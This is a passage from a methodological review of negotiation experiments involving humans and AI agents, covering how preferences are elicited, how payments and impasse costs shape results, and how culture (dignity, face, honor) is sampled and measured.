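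The additive formula also assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others. In practice, an apology may feel sincere when it comes with a refund but insulting when it replaces one. And a seller who refuses refunds on principle may dislike a partial refund as much as a full one, although under the formula the partial refund is half as bad.

More detailed questions can solve part of this problem. Inspire, an early web-based system for negotiating across borders, asked users to rate the issues, then every option within each issue, and finally several complete agreements. It calculated the points that best fit those ratings. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) reports that more than 300 people from countries including India, Finland and Korea used Inspire in its first eight months. With this method, half a refund doesn't have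 to be worth half the points of a full refund, but the value of an apology still can't depend on the refund.

However, people are not very good at expressing priorities as numbers. Wachowicz and Roszkowska describe experiments in which Inspire users negotiated a contract on behalf of a musician or an entertainment company. The users read a description of their client's priorities, with bar charts, and converted it into points. Their points often ranked the options in a different order from the client's. For one pair, these errors moved the Nash solution from seven concerts, a 2.5% royalty and $200,000 to five concerts, a 2% royalty and $150,000. Participants in a dispute have to convert their own feelings into points without a chart to guide them.

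Some participants may also divide their points dishonestly. A seller who expects to lose the argument over the refund but to receive an apology could put all 100 points on the apology. Under the first agreement in the table, this would raise the seller's score from 45.4 to 100 and increase the bonus. Hale and Gratch tie the bonus to the points so that people will pursue their stated priorities. This probably works, but it gives people no reason to state those priorities truthfully. In KODIS, the screen for dividing the points doesn't explain the bonus, which may keep newcomers from seeing the opportunity. The written reasons are also a rough check, because it is hard to explain convincingly why only an apology matters.

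### When priorities change

The score also assumes that people's priorities don't change during the talks. Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their priorities again after the dispute, and the average rank correlation between the two sets was .58, where 1 would mean that the order had stayed the same. Someone who swapped their first and second priorities, and also their third and fourth, would have a correlation of .6.

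Some of this may be forgetfulness or carelessness, but other experiments suggest that negotiating also changes what people want. In *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), participants negotiated the terms of a student loan face to face. They came to like a proposal more after they had offered or accepted it. Those who played the loan officer also came to like proposals less when the student had made them, but those who played the student didn't react this way to the officer's proposals.

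Gimpel, in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, tested whether the other side's offers could have a similar effect. In 2005, students in Germany negotiated an apartment lease with a simple program, which included an elevator in every offer to one group and in none to another. A second landlord then offered everyone the same lease, and the students stated how much the rent would have to drop for them to give up the elevator. Those who had seen it in every offer wanted a reduction about 2.6 times as large. In a similar test with a balcony, the reduction was eight times as large. Gimpel's explanation is that people start to feel entitled to whatever the other side keeps offering. The groups had only 7 to 14 students each, and their choices didn't affect their pay, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

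If this is right, an AI can change the goals of the person it negotiates with. Suppose an AI seller offers an apology in every message and human sellers rarely do. Buyers who face the AI may come to see an apology as the least they are owed, but the points they assigned to it beforehand will still be low.

Data from Inspire are mixed on how much this matters. Gimpel cites an analysis by Cray and Kersten in which 60.2% of agreements were inefficient by the users' own points, so at least one side could have gained without the other losing. When the system suggested such improvements, only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept them. Vetschera found that people's behavior contradicted their stated points in about a quarter of cases. Changed priorities could explain both results, but Gimpel acknowledges that people may also have been tired of bargaining or unwilling to admit that they could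 have done better.

*The Impact of Preference Structures in Multi-Issue Negotiations* offers more encouraging evidence. Some Inspire users entered points that seemed to be mistakes, such as a buyer who gave more points to a higher price, yet they negotiated in line with those points. Overall, stated points seem to be a reasonable guide to what most people pursue, but too imprecise for a difference of a few points to mean much.

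Researchers should fix each negotiator's points before the first message, as KODIS does. Inspire allowed users to revise theirs during the talks, and Kersten and Noronha noticed that some did so often, apparently to make the graph of their scores end high. They speculated that this might reflect the users' cultural background but didn't test it. If it does, scores based on revised points would make negotiators from some cultures look better than they are.

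It is still worth asking participants to divide 100 points again after the talks and scoring each agreement with both the original and the new points. If an AI does better than human negotiators on both scores, the result doesn't depend on which set reflects the participants' real priorities. The original points should remain the main measure, because people tend to convince themselves that they like what they have just accepted.

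### Comparing pairs with different problems

Assigned preferences are better for ranking AI models by skill because every model faces the same problem. Elicited preferences seem worth the extra work when the aim is to test whether an AI can settle disputes with people who want different things, but the researcher then has to account for differences between negotiating pairs.

For example, suppose sellers in one country have the average priorities, and sellers in another have the priorities of the seller who put 50.7 points on the buyer's review. All buyers have the average priorities, and every pair in both countries reaches the first agreement in the table. The joint outcome is 131.4 in the first country and 151.8 in the second. Negotiators in the second country seem better, although every pair agreed to the same terms.

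One solution is to control for integrative potential, which means comparing pairs statistically as if they all had the same potential. Chawla and colleagues did this when studying which tactics went with better results, and their findings generally held. Hale and Gratch included potential when they compared AI mediators with human ones. In KODIS, though, this control has the same problem with apologies. It can also hide differences that a cross-cultural study is meant to find, such as an AI doing worse in one country because people's priorities there leave little to trade. Leaving out that difference is reasonable for judging the AI's skill but misleading for predicting how it would perform in that country.

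Another solution is to divide each pair's joint outcome by the highest one it could have reached. This maximum is easy to calculate in KODIS. It is the sum of the larger of the two people's points for the refund and for each review, plus both people's points for an apology. It comes to 131.4 in the first country and 151.8 in the second, so all the pairs score 100%. Dividing by the maximum seems better than controlling for potential, because it handles apologies correctly. But the percentages can make a poor agreement look good, since even the worst possible one gives the average pair 68.6 points, or 52% of the maximum. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the walk-away values first.

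Researchers can also give the AI the same priorities every time. In the experiment by Hale and Gratch, GPT-4o always played the buyer with the average KODIS points, so only the sellers' priorities varied. This makes the AI's disputes easier to compare with one another, but not with human disputes in which buyers choose their own points. If human buyers reached more agreements than the AI, that might be because they wanted things that sellers were more willing to give.

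*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* brought its simulations closer to the human baseline by drawing the models' priorities at random to match the distribution among KODIS participants. But some models negotiated in ways inconsistent with those priorities. A researcher who gives an AI a set of points therefore needs to check that it pursues them. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the AI bargained badly or that it was pursuing something else.

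The randomized waiting room suggested earlier would solve this better. An AI that takes a person's place in a dispute could take over that person's 100 points along with the role. Each seller would then face a buyer with the same priorities whether the software assigned the human or the AI, so any difference in the results could not come from what the buyer wanted at the start.

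## Paying participants and pricing failure

Someone who plays a cheated buyer in an experiment hasn't lost any money and never wanted the jersey. A cash bonus gives that person something real to lose. The researcher must then decide how much to pay people who don't reach an agreement. That amount affects how often talks fail and how to interpret a failure.

### What it costs to walk away in KODIS

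In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Hale and colleagues paid every participant a base of $3.50 for about 20 minutes, or $10.50 an hour. People who reached an agreement also earned up to $3 in proportion to their points, at 3 cents a point. People who reached an impasse got a fixed 70 cents.

An agreement worth *U* points pays more than an impasse only if 0.03 × *U* > 0.70, so *U* must exceed 23.3. Participants who care only about money should therefore accept 24 points and walk away from 23.

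In the failed negotiation described earlier, the seller offered to remove both reviews, with no refund or apology. For a buyer with average KODIS priorities, that deal is worth 16 points, or 48 cents, which is 22 cents less than walking away pays. The buyer may therefore have earned more by leaving, though the exit looks like a burst of temper. A seller with average priorities would have scored 69.2 points and earned about $2.08 from the deal, so the impasse cost the seller $1.38.

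The 70 cents also shrinks the zone of possible agreement. If an impasse paid nothing, 44 of the 48 possible agreements would leave both the average buyer and the average seller better off than walking away. With the 70 cents, only 32 do.

However, participants may not have known about this payment. Before entering the waiting room, they were told on screen that they would get $3 for an agreement, minus a deduction for each goal they failed to achieve, and that they could lose the whole bonus. The screen didn't mention the 70 cents. A buyer who expected nothing from an impasse would have thought that walking away from the 16-point offer cost 48 cents.

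About 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse. The recruitment page advertised an average bonus of $1.50, so a typical participant who walked away gave up about 80 cents. That is a smaller sacrifice than Hale and colleagues suggest when they call the impasses remarkable because participants forfeited a cash bonus. Future studies should state the impasse payment next to the bonus and check that people understand both. Fu and colleagues, for example, required participants to answer eight questions about the rules correctly before playing.

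At $10.50 an hour, two minutes of a participant's time are worth 35 cents, while ten more points are worth only 30 cents. Someone who could move on to another paid study therefore has little reason to spend two minutes haggling for ten points. A language model doesn't have this incentive to finish quickly, so some of an AI's success may come from people wanting to finish.

### Other prices for failure

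Hale and Gratch used the same dispute, base pay and maximum bonus in their September 2026 study of mediators, but they paid no bonus to anyone who walked away, so even a 16-point offer is worth 48 cents more than leaving. A person who walks away is clearly giving up money, so an impasse in their study is better evidence of anger or principle than one in KODIS.

Failure was far more common than in KODIS, even though it cost more: 87 of the 164 disputes (53%) ended in a walk-away. This doesn't show that the higher cost caused more impasses, because the study differed from KODIS in other ways. The human participants all lived in the United States and played the seller, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator, and they chose an AI buyer because many human buyers don't show anger.

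GPT-4o could also walk away. In one published dispute, the seller agreed to a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, then changed their mind and refused to deal with such a customer. GPT-4o then ended the talks. The published totals don't separate walk-aways by GPT-4o from those by sellers. This matters because a seller who walks away gives up their own bonus, while GPT-4o loses nothing by walking away and the seller still gets no bonus.

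The human mediators had a different incentive. They earned between $1.50 and $3 for an agreement, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the disputants achieved, and nothing for an impasse. Even a poor settlement paid at least half the maximum, so the mediators had a reason to push for any deal.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with a $3 base payment, up to $3 more for a good agreement and no bonus without one. But its instructions told participants that they weren't competing with their partner for the bonus and both could earn it. This is also true in KODIS, where one person's bonus isn't taken from the other's. Telling participants this probably encourages them to look for trades, so the instructions should be the same whether the partner is a person or an AI.

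Zhu and colleagues list the incentives for the business students in PieArena as course credit, individual feedback, a written analysis of their own negotiation and a $200 lottery for completed deals. The students had only one attempt and did not earn money for each point. If the lottery had one winner among the 82 students who reached a deal in the property sale, each student's chance would have been worth about $2.44, regardless of how good the deal was.

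This lottery conflicts with the scenario. Each role has a walk-away value, and a student offered slightly less should refuse, but refusing means giving up the chance of winning $200. About 92% of the sessions in each exercise with GPT-5 ended in a deal, and the lottery may have contributed to that. An impasse in PieArena is therefore weak evidence of how much money a student would sacrifice out of anger.

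Zhu and colleagues defend their approach by citing Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, which found that average bargaining behavior did not differ substantially between zero, low and high pay. However, Fu and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Sonnegård in which stronger incentives changed people's proposals. Averages can also hide changes in uncommon events such as impasses. It seems safer to pay participants for the points they earn and to choose deliberately how much failing to agree costs them.

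### Who loses when the AI loses

In KODIS, the mediator study and PieArena, nobody received the AI's earnings, so nobody lost money when it did badly. People might be gentler with an AI if they knew someone would bear its losses.

Fu and colleagues tested this in their Osaka experiment. Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split, which the second could accept or answer with a counterproposal. The first could then accept that or make a final proposal. If the second refused it, both got nothing. Each new stage multiplied the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

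Backward induction, which means reasoning from the last stage to the first, shows what purely self-interested players would do:

1. At stage three, the second player gets nothing by refusing, so they accept anything. The first player keeps all 100 points, which are now worth 100 × 0.6² = 36.
2. At stage two, the second player has to offer the first player something worth at least 36. An offer of 60 is just enough, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
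3. At stage one, the second player can therefore expect 16 points from refusing. The first player offers 16, keeps 84, and the game ends immediately.

Each of the 78 participants played ten rounds, with roles assigned at random each time. They received 500 yen for taking part, plus 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round. Godazgar and colleagues also paid for one random round out of ten, with a maximum bonus of £3.06. Because players don't know which round will count, they have a reason to take every round seriously.

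Fu and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 26. Participants in the first group played against each other. Those in the second played against an agent built on GPT-5.4 and knew that the agent's points would go to nobody. Those in the third faced the same agent, but each had a 50% chance of being paid based on the points an AI in the same role had won against someone else. The researchers did not explicitly say that points given to the AI could benefit another participant, but a survey afterwards suggested that people generally understood this.

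| | Human opponent | AI, no beneficiary | AI, possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| First offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair first offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Hardly anyone followed the self-interested strategy. Only one participant offered exactly 16, and one offered less. After adjusting for round and personal characteristics, people offered about 3.8 points (roughly 150 yen) more to a human than to an AI without a beneficiary.

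People offered the AI only about 0.2 points more when there was a possible beneficiary, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +3.5 points, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the effect of facing a human.

The beneficiary mattered more when people responded to offers. Fu and colleagues counted any offer below 50 as unfair. People refused 18 of 129 unfair first offers from the AI when it had no beneficiary, but only 3 of 126 when another participant might benefit. The responses came from just 26 people per group, but the difference was still significant when the analysis accounted for this.

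These refusals look like protests. The AI nearly always opened with 40, and a second player who refused could not do better than that, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 at the next stage. People were much less willing to protest when another participant might lose money as a result. The payment rule makes this more convincing, because it gave their own points a 50% chance of not counting. That halved the average cost of refusing, so they should have refused more often if they cared only about their own money.

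Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, using a simpler game in which one refusal leaves both players with nothing. Their participants generally treated people and algorithms alike, but were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings benefited a person. Nobuyuki Hanaki worked on both studies, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

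It is unclear how far this applies to disputes, because the Osaka game had a single issue and no grievance. The beneficiary was also a fellow participant, whereas a customer who thinks a shop has cheated them may be glad to make its owner lose money.

Researchers could test this in the jersey dispute with a version of the Osaka payment rule. In the randomized waiting room suggested earlier, an AI takes over an absent person's role and priorities. A coin toss could decide whether that person's bonus depends on their own dispute or the one where the AI represented them. The AI's mistakes could then cost that person money, so participants should be told this before they start.

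### What the AI is trying to achieve

A bonus can't motivate a language model, so its instructions and training have to. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the rules of the game, it did not simply maximize its points. In extra tests, it accepted an offer of 24 points only 30% of the time and an offer of 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed to keep 40 points, which were worth only 16 by then. Refusing 24 therefore left it at least 8 points worse off if the other side accepted its proposal.

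Its behavior also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers repeated the task and asked it to explain its choice, the share of first offers at 40 points fell from 97% to 75%, and 10% of its offers were now exactly 16. Liang and Xu similarly caution that their supply-contract negotiation results reflect the instructions they used rather than a bias built into each model.

The instructions should therefore state the payoff for ending without a deal. Under the KODIS payment rule, an AI buyer that doesn't know about the 70 cents might accept 16 points when a person who knew would walk away. Even a clear walk-away value isn't always enough. Zhu and colleagues first screened models with a scenario that had no acceptable deal, and most of the models they went on to test had to walk away in all six attempts. In later negotiations between models, ERNIE-4.5 fell short of the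 walk-away standard about 5% of the time. The researchers suggest that such models may be biased toward closing a deal.

Before language models could follow detailed instructions, researchers mostly built an agent's goals into its training. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this could go wrong in Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player can score up to 10 points, and both get zero if they don't agree.

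The standard method was to train one model to imitate human conversations, then train a copy to earn as many points as possible by negotiating against the original. But about 80% of the human conversations had ended in agreement, so the imitation model tended to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal worth zero to itself and 8 points to its opponent. As a result, the copy never learned that an unreasonable demand could make someone walk away.

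Chawla and colleagues tried two solutions. The first was to change the reward, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *a* × max(0, *x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*) − *b* × max(0, *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's score and *x<sub>j</sub>* is its partner's. The "selfish" agents had *a* = *b* = 0, so only their own score counted. The "fair" agents had *a* = *b* = 0.75, which penalized inequality in either direction. For example, a fair agent that won 8 points to its partner's 4 received a reward of 8 − 0.75 × (8 − 4) = 5. If each won 6 points, its reward was 6, so it learned to prefer the even split.

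The second solution was to give some agents a different practice partner, a selfish agent that refused to compromise. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both sides got zero. This taught the agents what they lost by failing to reach a deal, without rewarding them for being fair.

The researchers then had 583 conversations between the resulting six agents and American online workers.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No agreement |
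|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Chawla and colleagues favor the selfish agent that practiced against another selfish agent. It had the highest joint outcome, 12.09 points, but mainly because its human partners did well. Its own score was slightly below those of two fair agents, and the differences between the agents' own scores weren't significant. The more convincing result is that practicing against a tough partner cut the selfish agent's failure rate from 19.8% to 9.7%.

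When the talks succeeded, selfish agents earned more points than fair ones (6.79 against 6.28), but their failures cancelled out this advantage because an impasse earned zero. If an impasse had earned 23.3% of the maximum, as in KODIS, and everyone had behaved the same way, the gap between the selfish and fair agents that practiced with the imitation model would have shrunk from 0.41 points to 0.07. An agent's ranking can therefore depend on how many points the researcher assigns to an impasse.

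Participants in this experiment received $2 for about ten minutes and entered a lottery in which 15 winners got $10 each, with better odds for those who performed well and made an effort. The lottery was worth about 26 cents per conversation, so participants had little money to lose by walking away from a selfish agent.

### The same bonus in different countries

KODIS offered the same dollar bonus to people from more than 75 countries. Suppose an hour of ordinary work pays $20 in one country and $2 in another. A buyer who turns down an agreement worth 50 points to punish a rude seller receives 70 cents instead of $1.50. The lost 80 cents equals about two and a half minutes of work in the first country and 24 minutes in the second.

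The break-even point is still 23.3 points in both countries, but walking away in anger costs far more in the second. If people there walk away less often, a researcher might attribute this to a culture of restraint when the reason is money. In pairs from different countries, the person who needs the bonus less can more easily threaten to leave, and the other person's concessions might then look like cultural politeness.

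Hale and colleagues did not vary the bonus, so KODIS can't show whether this happened. The conflicting evidence on pay and bargaining doesn't settle it either. Adjusting the results for national income would help only a little. Participants named the country where they had spent most of their lives, which may not be where they live now, and people who take paid online studies may not earn a typical local wage.

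Researchers could instead adjust the bonus to local wages. This would make the stakes more equal, but people would receive different amounts for the same work, which is hard to justify when they are negotiating with each other.

A better test would vary the bonus at random within each country. Half the pairs could earn up to $3 each, with 70 cents for an impasse, and the other half up to $9, with $2.10 for an impasse, so the break-even point would be the same for everyone. If tripling the stakes barely changed how often people walked away, income would be a less likely explanation for differences between countries. If it changed their behavior a lot, researchers would need to account for stakes before drawing conclusions about culture.

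Comparing human and AI partners within one country is less of a problem, provided that partners are assigned at random. But the size of the AI's advantage could still depend on the stakes, so a result from one country might not hold in another where $3 is worth much more.

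## Sampling and measuring culture

A researcher could define a participant's culture as the country they come from, the language they negotiate in, or the norms they report for the people around them. These definitions can conflict. A woman who grew up in Mexico, lives in Texas and negotiates in English would count as Mexican by country and American by language, and the norms she reports might match neither group.

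Country is the easiest measure of culture to record, and experiments that tested agents in Lebanon, Israel and the United States compared people this way. But country alone doesn't explain a difference. If Mexican buyers walk away more often than Canadian ones, the reason could be lower wages, trouble arguing in English or a norm about insults. Researchers can test the last explanation by asking people about norms.

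For decades, researchers mostly explained cultural differences by how far a society puts the individual before the group. In *Lacking pluralism*, Schoen (2020) reviewed negotiation studies that used this scale and found contradictory results on whether people compete or cooperate, how much information they share and how they solve problems. Newer studies, including KODIS, often sort cultures into three types instead.

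### Dignity, face and honor

*Within- and between-culture variation* (Leung and Cohen, 2011) distinguishes cultures by where a person's sense of worth comes from.

In a dignity culture, worth is inherent. People judge themselves by their own standards, so an insult doesn't lower their sense of worth much. In a face culture, people get their worth from others by fulfilling their role in a stable hierarchy, and humility and harmony matter a great deal. In an honor culture, worth also depends on reputation, but people have to claim and defend it, often on behalf of their family. Researchers usually treat northwestern Europe and the English-speaking countries as dignity cultures, East Asia as face cultures, and the Middle East, North Africa, Latin America and South Asia as honor cultures.

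Hale and colleagues write that when someone breaks a norm, people in dignity cultures might shrug, those in honor cultures might respond with open anger, especially if family is involved, and those in face cultures might stop showing emotion. In the jersey dispute, the sick nephew and the public insult would both give a buyer from an honor culture reason for anger. A buyer from a face culture might seem calm but be just as offended, and an AI that mistook the calm for satisfaction could misjudge how close the two sides were to an agreement.

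The predictions about tactics and joint outcomes depend on trust. Negotiators who trust each other can reveal their priorities, which helps them find trades. If they fear the other side will exploit this information, they withhold it and press for concessions. The account predicts more of this competitive behavior in face and honor cultures, where a negotiator's standing is also at stake.

### Negotiators in the United States, China and Qatar

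*Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016) tested these predictions with one country of each type: the United States for dignity, China for face and Qatar for honor. The participants were undergraduates in the social sciences and humanities at prestigious universities. They negotiated a new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country.

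The Chinese and Qatari students competed more than the Americans, shared less information, created less value and divided it less equally. Two of the researchers explained these results in an interview, IÉSEG's *International business negotiation*. They said the Americans wanted an outcome that was good for both sides, while in China and Qatar people in a new relationship may first have to establish who ranks higher.

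The Chinese result suggests that a culture that values harmony does not always produce cooperative negotiators. Jingjing Yao, one of the two researchers, says that people in China may seek harmony with friends and family but negotiate more aggressively with a new business partner.

This makes it risky to apply the findings to disputes, since the students were making a deal with a new partner and had no grievance. Insults may also affect how people negotiate. Jimena Ramirez-Marin, the other researcher in the interview, cites a study by Fieke Harinck and colleagues in which negotiators from honor cultures were more generous than those from dignity cultures when they did not feel threatened. In the jersey dispute, both sides read an insult before they start, so it can't show how they would have behaved without one.

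The design also has only one country of each type. Qatar differs from the United States in wealth, religion, law, language and much else, and any of these differences could have contributed to the results. Showing that honor was the cause would take samples from several honor cultures that differ in other ways. Adding more Qatari students would only make the estimates for that group more precise.

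### Support and criticism

Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues (2017), in *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms*, developed a questionnaire and tested it with people from 26 cultures. It distinguished the dignity, face and honor regions from one another and helped explain differences in which negotiation tactics people considered normal. But the participants were MBA students in the United States, who may not be typical of people in the countries they left.

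Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2021) got less clear-cut results in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute of...*, which surveyed 5,064 students in 24 countries. The students rated three statements about the people around them. The honor statement, for example, was that these people feel they should defend their family's reputation.

By the researchers' count, 22 of the 29 samples scored highest on the cultural type that earlier work would suggest. But both American samples, from Iowa and South Carolina, scored highest on honor, as did the one from Beijing. None of the six Latin American samples scored highest on honor, and both Mexican samples scored highest on dignity. A researcher who used these American students to represent dignity and the Mexican students to represent honor would have mislabeled both groups.

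One statement per type is a crude measure, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, but the results still give good reason to measure norms in every sample instead of inferring them from geography. Smith and colleagues also argue that calling a country "an honor culture" is unhelpful, because every group follows all three sets of norms to some extent, and groups differ mainly in how often situations bring each one out.

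It is also unclear why the Chinese and Qatari students created less value. *Negotiation Strategy* (Brett, Ramirez-Marin and Galoni, 2021) combined 3,899 negotiations from 76 samples. The usual measures of tactics predicted the joint outcome in Western samples, but not significantly in those from East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. Something other than sharing less information may therefore explain the Chinese and Qatari results, or the measures may miss tactics that matter more in those regions.

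One such tactic could be making offers that cover several issues at once. Suppose a buyer's first offer demands a refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The second drops the apology and the third drops the demand to remove the review, but both still demand the refund. The seller can work out that the refund matters most without either side having to state its priorities. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) found that negotiators with low trust used such offers more than those with high trust, and that these offers were associated with better joint outcomes.

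The KODIS menu requires each formal offer to cover all four issues, so everyone has to make package offers. This could help distrustful pairs and make cultures look more alike than they would in free conversation.

### The KODIS questionnaire

Before the dispute, KODIS participants answered 18 questions about dignity, face and honor on seven-point scales. Hale and colleagues asked them to think of their own culture and rate statements such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor." A high honor score therefore means someone sees honor as important in their culture, though they may reject that norm themselves.

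The average score was 31.2 for dignity, 26.0 for face and 24.3 for honor. If each type had six questions, the average answers were 5.2, 4.3 and 4.1. Honor scores varied the most, with a standard deviation of 7.0, compared with 4.0 for dignity.

Scores for dignity, face and honor were only weakly related. The correlation was .17 between dignity and face and .07 between face and honor, and Hale and colleagues report no significant correlation between dignity and honor. The first pair shares about 3% of its variation (the square of the correlation) and the second about 0.5%, so the three scales seem to measure different things. Honor correlated more strongly with willingness to take risks (.22), so a study that links honor to walking away should check that risk-taking doesn't explain the link.

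Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which can raise all three scores. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, the average answer to all three statements ranged from 3.43 to 4.90 across samples, on a six-point scale. They corrected for the tendency to agree by comparing each answer with the same person's average. Someone who answers 6, 5 and 4 then gets the same result as someone who answers 4, 3 and 2.

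This correction makes each person's three scores add up to zero, so a high score on one type forces the others down. If the three scores vary equally, their average correlation is −.5, even when the norms themselves are unrelated. Smith and colleagues found correlations between samples of −.72, −.58 and −.15, which average −.48. These correlations are therefore poor evidence that dignity, face and honor are opposites. Researchers should report results with and without the correction.

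### Five groups of countries

Hale and colleagues also used the three scores to group countries. Their method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of center points and assigns each country to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its countries and repeats until the groups stop changing. They included countries that appeared at least ten times in the human pairs and settled on five groups:

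- Poland, Greece, Mexico and Turkey
- the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada
- Italy, France and Portugal
- Nigeria and South Africa
- Sweden

The first group is fairly close to the theory's honor cultures, apart from Poland, and the second looks like its dignity cultures. The list includes no East Asian countries, so researchers can't use KODIS to test the theory's predictions for the region most associated with face.

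Sweden's separate group deserves little weight because it rests on only 13 people, two in the only all-Swedish pair and 11 in mixed pairs. If scores within each country varied as much as they did in the whole sample, the average honor score would be uncertain by about 4 points in either direction for Swedes, and about 0.3 points for the 1,768 Americans in human pairs. Clustering treats both averages as equally reliable, so a few unusual Swedes could have put Sweden in its own group.

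### Who took part

The counts below for nine of the countries show how much of KODIS is American. Each mixed pair counts once for each of its two countries.

| Country | People in human pairs | Pairs within the country | Mixed pairs | Disputes with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,768 | 826 | 116 | 498 |
| United Kingdom | 386 | 148 | 90 | 41 |
| Canada | 345 | 135 | 75 | 15 |
| Mexico | 254 | 96 | 62 | 95 |
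| South Africa | 211 | 84 | 43 | 51 |
| Portugal | 57 | 9 | 39 | 5 |
| Poland | 39 | 6 | 27 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Sweden | 13 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

KODIS includes people from more than 75 countries, but it can support comparisons among only about five. Five countries account for 98% of the pairs in which both people came from the same country. Both people were American in half of the 1,656 human pairs, and two-thirds of the people who negotiated with GPT-4 were American.

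Mixed pairs are spread even more thinly. The 13 countries that Hale and colleagues list separately allow 78 different two-country combinations. Even if all 341 mixed pairs had come from those countries, there would be an average of only about four per combination.

The scenario, questionnaire and chat in KODIS were all in English, which narrows the sample further because the Mexican participants had to know enough English to argue about a refund. They are probably more educated than most Mexicans and more familiar with American habits, which could make Mexico and the United States look more similar than they are. But arguing in a second language could also create differences, if people sound blunter than they intend or give up because they can't explain themselves.

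The recruitment page also listed a desktop computer with audio as a requirement, which excludes people who only have a phone, and participants had to be on Prolific. The survey by Smith and colleagues, which collected samples online or on paper depending on what suited the location, suggests whom online recruitment can miss. The students who answered online came from countries with an average income of $37,767 per person, adjusted for prices, compared with $26,782 for those who answered on paper. The samples from Iraq, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were all on paper.

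### How to compare cultures fairly

The number of pairs should depend on the difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the true failure rate is 18% in one country, as in KODIS overall, and 28% in another. A study would need about 280 pairs from each country to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and only the United States has that many in KODIS.

Testing whether an AI works better in one country than another requires a large sample. Suppose the failure rate is 18% with human partners in both countries and with the AI in the first country, but 28% with the AI in the second. Detecting this difference would take roughly 500 disputes in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in total. Mexico has 95 disputes with GPT-4, and Canada has 15.

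To support a claim about honor rather than about a single country such as Mexico, a study also needs several countries with high honor scores and several with low ones. Recruiting 300 pairs from each of eight countries would be better than recruiting 30 from each of eighty.

Researchers should include both same-country and mixed pairs, because people may negotiate differently with foreigners. *Strategic Adaptation in Intercultural Negotiation* (Ramirez-Marin, Brett and colleagues, 2015) compared Spaniards and Americans. American pairs reached better joint outcomes than Spanish pairs. In mixed pairs, the Spaniards did better than the Americans, but the joint outcome was lower, and the Spaniards still earned less than Americans who negotiated with each other. The mixed pairs negotiated in Spanish, which may have helped the Spaniards.

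An AI has no nationality, so the right human baseline depends on whom it replaces. A company replacing local staff should compare the AI with pairs from the same country, while one replacing a foreign call center should compare it with mixed pairs. For Nigeria, KODIS has only mixed pairs.

Each participant should answer the culture questionnaire as well as name a country, and the analysis should separate the two. One way is to model each person's result as

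*Y<sub>ij</sub>* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>(*H<sub>ij</sub>* − *M<sub>j</sub>*) + *b*<sub>2</sub>*M<sub>j</sub>* + *u<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is the result of person *i* in country *j*, *H<sub>ij</sub>* is that person's honor score and *M<sub>j</sub>* is the country's average. The coefficient *b*<sub>1</sub> compares people within a country, and *b*<sub>2</sub> compares countries. The last two terms cover everything else that is particular to the country and the person. The analysis must also account for the effect that two people in the same dispute have on each other's results.

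The questionnaire only helps if its statements mean the same thing everywhere, which researchers check in stages. First, the same statements should group together in every country. Second, each statement, such as the one about defending honor, should be equally closely tied to the overall honor score in every country. If that holds, researchers can compare correlations between countries. To compare averages, they must also show that people from different countries who see honor as equally important give the same answer to each statement. None of the measures that Smith and colleagues used has fully passed such tests across all their samples. They argue that this is common in studies of many countries and may be a reasonable trade-off for including so many.

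Translation needs similar care. Smith and colleagues had native speakers translate their survey and other people translate it back into English, then discussed and corrected the differences. A dispute is harder to translate than a survey because the insults must be equally harsh in every language and participants in every country must want the jersey. Testing the scenario on a small group in each country would show whether it makes people equally angry. The AI also has to negotiate in each language, and its behavior may change with the language.

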